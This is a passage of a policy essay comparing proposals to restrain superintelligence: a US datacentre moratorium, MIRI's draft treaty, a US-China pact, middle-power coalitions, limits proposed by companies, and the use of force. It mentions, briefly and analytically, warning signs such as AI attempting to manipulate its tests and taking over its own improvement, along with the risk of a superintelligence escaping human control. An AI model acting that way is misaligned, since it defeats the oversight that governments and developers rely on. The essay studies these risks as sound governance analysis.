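Yudkowsky doesn't name the proposal, but his description fits the one promoted by Senator Bernie Sanders. Sanders called for a national moratorium on datacentre construction in December 2025 (Davidson, *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium*, 2025). The bill he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced in March 2026 included the export ban, which they said would stop a global race (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026).

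The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would stop companies from building or upgrading AI datacentres in the United States. Companies could still use their existing datacentres to train new models, so the bill would delay superintelligence less than a complete halt would. The moratorium would last until Congress passed laws requiring the government to approve AI products before release. Those laws would also have to protect jobs, share AI companies' wealth with the public, and keep datacentres from raising electricity bills, among other conditions.

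Nat Purser, a policy advocate, thinks the moratorium would fail even as a safety measure. In Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*, she points to Singapore, which paused new datacentres from 2019 to 2022 while construction in the region continued. Microsoft, Google and Amazon have committed billions of dollars to Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. This is good evidence that when one country bans new datacentres, construction can move to its neighbours. It is weaker evidence against a ban combined with export controls, because Singapore had no power over its neighbours' supply of chips.

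The export ban works somewhat like the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions. It would reduce leakage and give other governments a reason to regulate AI. But the Montreal restrictions applied to countries outside a treaty that many governments had already accepted, whereas this bill would cut off every country without laws comparable to those it requires from Congress. Few countries are likely to have such laws, and a government that strictly regulated dangerous AI could still lose access to chips because its rules on jobs or electricity fell short. Purser also warns that long-lasting export controls encourage countries such as China to develop their own chips. The American advantage would then shrink while the United States was using it to press demands unrelated to safety.

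Opponents say a halt would let China take the lead. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum compared a moratorium to waving a "surrender flag", and Democratic Senator John Fetterman agreed, according to PBS's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*. President Trump said in September that the country would not be "putting on brakes".

Support has nevertheless grown. Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June with nine cosponsors and kept the export ban, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). After the midterm elections, the Republican senator Josh Hawley also called for a moratorium, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026) reports that leading and incoming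 House Democrats did the same days later.

Much of this support comes from anger about electricity costs and local pollution. A national moratorium would probably fail the necessity test for those harms, because governments have less burdensome options. Hawley, for example, has cosponsored a bill that would require datacentres to have their own source of power. For superintelligence, the moratorium could pass the suitability test if the export ban slowed rivals and governments used the extra time, but it couldn't remove the danger by itself.

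### Safety research and the careful leader

A country that keeps building AI can still reduce the risk to others. Knowledge of how to control powerful AI is a best-shot good, like the recipe for a vaccine, because one laboratory could discover a method and publish it for everyone. Suppose five projects each carry a 10% risk, for a total risk of 41%, and research could lower each project's risk to 2%. The total would fall to about 10% if all five used the results, and to 17% if one refused. That 17% is half the 34% that would remain if one project stopped and the other four continued without the research.

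Once such a method is found, every developer would still have to use it, just as eradicating smallpox required vaccination everywhere as well as a vaccine. If the method makes AI slower or more expensive, a developer in a hurry may leave it out. A modest improvement also achieves little if each project is almost certain to be fatal. Lowering the risk per project from 90% to 80% still leaves the combined risk from five projects above 99.9%.

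A careful developer might also reduce the risk by being first. Suppose whoever builds the first superintelligence can use it to protect the world from later ones, so that only the first project's risk counts. If the leader's risk is 10% and its nearest rival's is 40%, a halt by the leader alone quadruples the risk. A leader eight months ahead could instead spend up to eight months on safety and still finish first. This is the best argument against a national halt, and it also applies to a company deciding whether to stop.

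The argument assumes that the leader is more careful than its rivals, that it will use its lead to work on safety, and that it can stop others without causing a war or seizing power for itself. Competition makes the second assumption doubtful, since a company that fears being overtaken has reason to skip tests. The unilateralist's curse weakens the first. If five developers each estimate the danger and build when they think it is low enough, the first to build may well be the one that underestimated it most, though each may sincerely believe it is the most careful.

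Some developers say they would prefer not to race. Sanders's office notes that Hassabis said in January he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries would pause too. In February Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on similar terms. By September the heads of both OpenAI and Anthropic had called for a slowdown. Such statements are weak evidence of what developers would do, because nobody has to act on them until everyone else agrees. If the developers are sincere, though, their situation is closer to an assurance game than a prisoner's dilemma, and they need a way to be sure that the others have stopped.

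## Judge proposals for international agreements on AI

The ozone and climate cases suggest five questions to ask about any agreement to restrain AI: who must join, what it limits, how members would spot a breach, why outsiders would join, and what would happen to a country that refused. The Montreal Protocol's members had workable answers to all five, but the Kyoto Protocol's members had no answer to the last.

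### Lessons from five security agreements

Like AI, nuclear, chemical and biological technologies have both peaceful and military uses. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares five agreements that restrict such technologies and examines how countries broke or undermined each one.

The clearest lesson from past weapons treaties concerns inspection. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but gives nobody the power to inspect. The Soviet Union joined it and secretly ran a weapons programme with more than 50,000 staff until 1991. Western governments learned how large the programme was only when members of its staff defected. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can demand an inspection of another member at 12 hours' notice, and the other cannot refuse. But no member used this power in the treaty's first 25 years.

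Inspectors are also better at checking known sites than at finding secret ones. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) confirmed that Iran had broken its obligations only after an exiled opposition group exposed the country's hidden nuclear work in 2002.

Sharing power is difficult too. The IAEA reserves 13 of the 35 seats on its board for countries with advanced nuclear technology and fills the rest by election. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary system for coordinating exports of arms and sensitive technology, makes every decision by consensus, so Russia has been able to block updates to the lists of controlled goods, and the other members cannot expel it. A treaty between two countries avoids this deadlock, but their other disputes can undermine it. Russia halted American inspections of its nuclear forces in 2022 and suspended the New START arms treaty the next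 year, citing Western support for Ukraine.

Countries also want to protect their secrets. In 2001 the United States rejected a plan for checking compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, partly to protect companies' confidential information and partly because it doubted that inspectors would catch a country determined to cheat. AI companies also guard their models. Wasil and colleagues mention chips that would automatically alert an international authority to forbidden uses. Such chips might reveal less than letting a rival's inspectors read the code. Wasil and colleagues also recommend expert staff who can keep the rules up to date, and benefits for members, like the help with nuclear power that the IAEA provides.

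Enforcement was weak in most of the five cases. The IAEA and its chemical weapons counterpart depend on the UN Security Council for serious penalties, and Russia used its veto to protect Syria after Syria used chemical weapons. A powerful country can also wreck an agreement by openly leaving it. The United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying, and Iran later reduced its compliance.

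### A draft treaty to halt superintelligence

The most detailed proposal for AI comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the American organisation that Yudkowsky founded. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty that would stop AI from becoming more capable, possibly for decades, while letting people keep using existing AI. The United States and China would lead it, and every other country would eventually have to join. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American halt alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a halt by both countries would gain perhaps two years before someone else did.

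The draft limits the amount of arithmetic that goes into training a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

| Size of a training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it in advance |
| More than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |

The upper limit is less than the computation used to train some models already released by 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its V3 model. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

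To enforce these limits, governments would gather AI chips in supervised datacentres. Within 120 days, every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be at a declared site. Sixteen H100s running at full speed perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would need about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one. But someone who hid 1,600 of them could exceed the upper limit in little more than a week. The treaty therefore depends on finding every large hidden stock of chips, for which Scher and colleagues would use sales records, electricity use, spies and whistleblowers.

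Better algorithms would weaken the limits over time. The computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take only 10²² in a little over four years, and nobody would need permission to train it. The draft would therefore also ban research that makes AI more capable. This ban looks like the weakest part of the plan. Scher and colleagues think it is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. But the Soviet Union hid a biological weapons programme that employed more people than that, and algorithm research would not need production plants, as that programme did.

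Countries outside the agreement would have a strong reason to join, because only members could own large numbers of AI chips. Those that refused would face export controls, then sanctions, and finally action to disrupt their AI work. Taiwan is a special case because it makes most of the world's AI chips and China claims it as its territory. Scher and colleagues propose copying the arrangement under which Taiwan accepts nuclear inspections without being a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

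Whether the treaty would be proportionate depends on how dangerous superintelligence is. If a 20-year halt delayed medical advances that would have saved a million people a year, 20 million more people would die. With 8 billion people at risk, the halt would still save more lives on average than were lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.25 percentage points. Someone who puts that chance at 10% could easily believe the halt would do this, but no halt could lower a 0.1% chance by that much.

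The draft also concentrates power. Its governing council would begin with only two members, the United States and China, and would act only when both agreed, so either could stop it from relaxing the limits for the rest of the world. Scher and colleagues reply that without a treaty, a handful of people at one company might end up in control of a superintelligence.

Their plan may already need revising. They warn that once an AI can do much of the work of developing better AI, governments would have to control the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI's growing ability to build its successors has driven much faster progress since about this summer.

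### A pact between the United States and China

The two leading AI powers could start with a lighter agreement. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) proposes that they agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research or making more sophisticated attempts to manipulate its tests. If the signs showed that AI was approaching a dangerous ability faster than safeguards could keep up, both countries would pause specified kinds of work. Wagman, who once led Israel's authority against money laundering, thinks compliance can't be checked perfectly. The aim is to make cheating risky and expensive enough that neither government wants to try it.

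An agreement to pause only when warning signs appear would require less of the United States and China than a halt, but warning signs are harder to measure than chips. They would also probably appear first in the country that was ahead. If the test were the share of research done by AI, the United States might have to pause before China did, and American officials would have a reason to dispute the measurement.

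A pact between the United States and China would last longer if the countries that supply chips supported it. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, Taiwan manufactures most of those chips, and South Korean companies make much of the memory the chips need. If the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea all refused to supply unsupervised datacentres, another country would struggle to take over the work that the United States and China had stopped.

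Access to the best chips would also be an obvious side payment to China, because American export controls prevent it from buying them. But unrestricted sales would make it easier for China to cheat. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants the United States to keep its controls while it seeks China's cooperation on safety, which would rule out this side payment. A possible compromise would be to sell chips only to datacentres that both countries can inspect.

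### Coalitions of middle powers

Middle powers, such as Britain, France, Canada, Japan and South Korea, have large economies but train few of the strongest models, so limiting only their own developers would reduce the danger very little. Their influence comes from what they buy and sell. They could bar companies from selling AI in their markets without outside inspection, or withhold equipment and memory from chipmakers that supplied uninspected datacentres.

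The Montreal Protocol's members could make a similar threat because they produced nearly all the world's CFCs. A coalition of middle powers would control only a few essential parts of the supply chain. ASML's machines contain American components, which has helped the US government limit their sale to China and would help it resist a boycott. The United States could also retaliate with tariffs, as it threatened to do over the charge on shipping emissions. Middle powers therefore seem unlikely to force either leading country to halt. They could still develop and test inspection methods on their own datacentres, so that a working system is ready if the United States and China want one.

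In September a group of leaders issued "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) responded for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, by urging immediate limits on the use of AI to improve itself. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Anthony Aguirre (2026), the institute's co-founder, welcomed the calls for coordination in world leaders' speeches at the United Nations but wanted practical solutions.

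### Limits proposed by AI companies

In his September essay, Amodei proposed slowing AI down in three steps. Each leading company would first give outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes coordination difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for safety research.

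Anthropic committed to the first step and has begun working with such evaluators. In November Amodei added principles for legislation, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. But he still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, made a different proposal on 30 November. Companies would agree on how far AI may exceed human ability and would raise the limit only after showing that their safeguards worked. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, reports that Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control of the future.

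A limit on AI capability requires a way to measure it, which is hard to find. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. On 4 December Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. Limiting it would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. A limit on one kind of progress could thus speed up another, much as limits on CFCs led companies to use HFCs.

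Neither plan adequately explains what would happen to those who refuse. Fauchet (2026), in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, objects that a company with stricter standards than its rivals falls behind, so voluntary limits reward whoever ignores them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, adds that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow, and doubts that the industry should regulate itself.

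A company's self-interest is a reason to check its proposal, but not to reject it. DuPont stood to gain from limits on CFCs, and its support helped bring about a treaty that worked. But governments wrote that treaty and applied it to DuPont's competitors too.

### How AI differs from CFCs

The ozone treaty is the most encouraging precedent for limiting a technology worldwide, but AI is a harder case in several ways.

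| | CFCs | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Producers | A small number of chemical companies | A few leading developers, but by mid-2025 there were already 50 to 100 models above the draft treaty's limit |
| Substitutes | Replacements for most uses within a few years | Existing models and specialised tools for many uses, but nothing that replaces a more capable general system |
| Science | An international panel reported in 1988 that ozone was thinning over the northern hemisphere | Experts disagree widely about the danger |
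| Cost of restraint | About $235 billion worldwide from 1987 to 2060 | Unknown, but possibly trillions of dollars |

Chip suppliers resemble CFC producers more than AI developers do, because there are so few chip suppliers. This is why most serious proposals start with chips.

Disagreement among scientists is a bigger obstacle. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. That share is remarkable, but most of the researchers put the chance lower. Governments also had measurements that showed the damage to the ozone layer while there was still time to repair it, whereas a superintelligence might give no such warning.

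The cost of restraint is hard to estimate. Karpf notes that Anthropic speaks of a potential market of $30 trillion. If limits reduced that by 2%, the loss would be $600 billion, well above the estimated cost of replacing CFCs everywhere. The cost could be much lower, since companies could keep selling their existing AI. But no AI company has a replacement product that would let it profit from a ban on its main one, as DuPont had with its new chemicals.

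### The case that a treaty would fail

Sceptics argue first that a government could gain by cheating. Two nuclear powers that attack each other both expect to lose, but a government might think it could win an AI race outright. Whether it would cheat depends on how dangerous it believes AI to be.

Suppose a government values being first to build a superintelligence at 100, and would lose 1,000 if the system escaped its control. If it puts the chance of that at *p*, cheating without getting caught is worth:

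100 × (1 − *p*) − 1,000 × *p*

If other countries catch it in time, it gains nothing and pays a penalty.

| Government's estimate of *p* | Value of cheating undetected | Chance of getting caught that deters it, if the penalty is 50 | The same, if the penalty is 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89 | 64% | 31% |
| 5% | 45 | 47% | 18% |
| 10% | −10 | Not needed | Not needed |

A government that puts the danger above about 9% would not cheat even if nobody were watching. One that sees little danger would comply only if it faced both good inspectors and a heavy penalty. Agreement on the science would therefore reduce the need for inspections and penalties. Trust also matters, because a government that thinks its rival is cheating expects to face the danger whether or not it holds back, and so has more reason to cheat.

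Another objection is that powerful countries ignore their promises and others let them. In the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders when it gave up the nuclear weapons on its territory. Russia invaded anyway. North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and tested its first nuclear bomb in 2006. Defenders of treaties point to the 21-year delay, though technical difficulties probably explain part of it. Even half that delay would be valuable for AI if researchers used it to learn how to control stronger systems, but a single failure of an AI agreement could matter far more than one more country with a nuclear bomb.

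Sceptics also doubt that governments can control chips as they control uranium. Enriching uranium takes specialised plants that are hard to disguise, whereas a state could spread AI training across thousands of ordinary servers. Such training would be much slower and would still need a great deal of hardware. The steady improvement of algorithms is a stronger objection, because it reduces the hardware that training needs. Unless the research ban worked, inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually home computers, so a treaty based on chips can gain time but probably can't hold indefinitely.

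The most troubling objection is that a treaty would restrain the countries and companies that keep their word and let the others build superintelligence first. Suppose that without a treaty the leading developer would reach superintelligence in two years, and that a secret project has a twentieth of that developer's resources. If the speed of progress is proportional to the square root of resources, the project would move about 22% as fast and take nearly nine years. Other governments would gain about seven years in which to find it or make AI safer. But if they did neither, the first superintelligence would belong to a government that had broken the treaty. The treaty is worthwhile only if inspectors are likely to find such a project within those years.

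### Force as a last resort

The hardest dispute is over what to do if sanctions fail. In a 2023 article for *Time*, Yudkowsky wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue datacentre by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war. Scher and colleagues are less explicit. Their draft would let members move from sanctions to other means of disrupting the work after a process for settling disputes. They point out that chips gathered in known places would be easier to disable.

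Supporters of this view argue that all law ultimately rests on force, and that a believable threat would rarely have to be carried out. They also argue that if a datacentre might kill everyone, destroying it would be self-defence.

International law doesn't clearly accept that reasoning. The UN Charter allows force only in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's approval. The council could authorise an attack on a small country's datacentre, but the United States, China and Russia could each veto approval for an attack on their own datacentres.

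Force can also backfire. In 1981 Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor, and the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the bombing led Iraq to begin a secret nuclear weapons programme. A country whose datacentre was attacked might likewise rebuild it underground.

A threat to bomb a nuclear-armed country is hard to believe, because carrying it out could start the kind of catastrophe the treaty is meant to prevent. Force could therefore help stop a small country that tried to build a superintelligence alone, but it can't replace the willing consent of the major powers.

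### What governments and companies have agreed so far

No country has accepted a binding international limit on how capable AI may become. The main commitments and plans of the past few months are these:

| | Who has accepted it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Six American companies | Safety teams, outside auditors and board oversight |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Six countries and ten companies | Outside testing and alerts about serious incidents |
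| Manchester Compact, planned for 2027 | Nobody yet | Human oversight, disclosure of risks, independent checks and beneficial use |
| UN framework, proposed in November 2026 | Nobody yet | Management of AI risks, with independent oversight |

President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business agreed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The name is misleading because the administration now uses "super intelligence" for all AI (The White House, *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence*, 2026). The companies promised to monitor their models for dangerous abilities and to keep them from breaking into other computer systems. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new legal requirements.

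On 3 December the companies agreed to set up their internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. They also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty, as Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) criticises the accord for giving no public authority the right to receive the auditors' reports. Without that right, a foreign government would have little way to know whether American companies were keeping their promises.

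The Paris Call has more members but requires little of them. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised outside testing only "where appropriate" and set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Separately, the White House took steps in September to set up a hotline between the United States and China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline would not set any limits, but it could help each government learn what the other considers dangerous.

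Some binding rules exist for narrower purposes. The European Union's AI Act requires companies that sell the most powerful models in the EU to assess and reduce serious risks, but it doesn't cap what a model can do. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI binds the countries that ratify it to protect human rights and democracy, but it exempts national security.

Britain wants to negotiate the Manchester Compact during its presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office calls on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The compact has a better starting point than the Paris Call because the G20 includes both the United States and China. However, the group works by consensus, so either country could block it.

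The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, wants countries to develop a global framework within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). A year could be enough. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol nine months after they began talks on its limits, but by then they had argued about CFCs for a decade.
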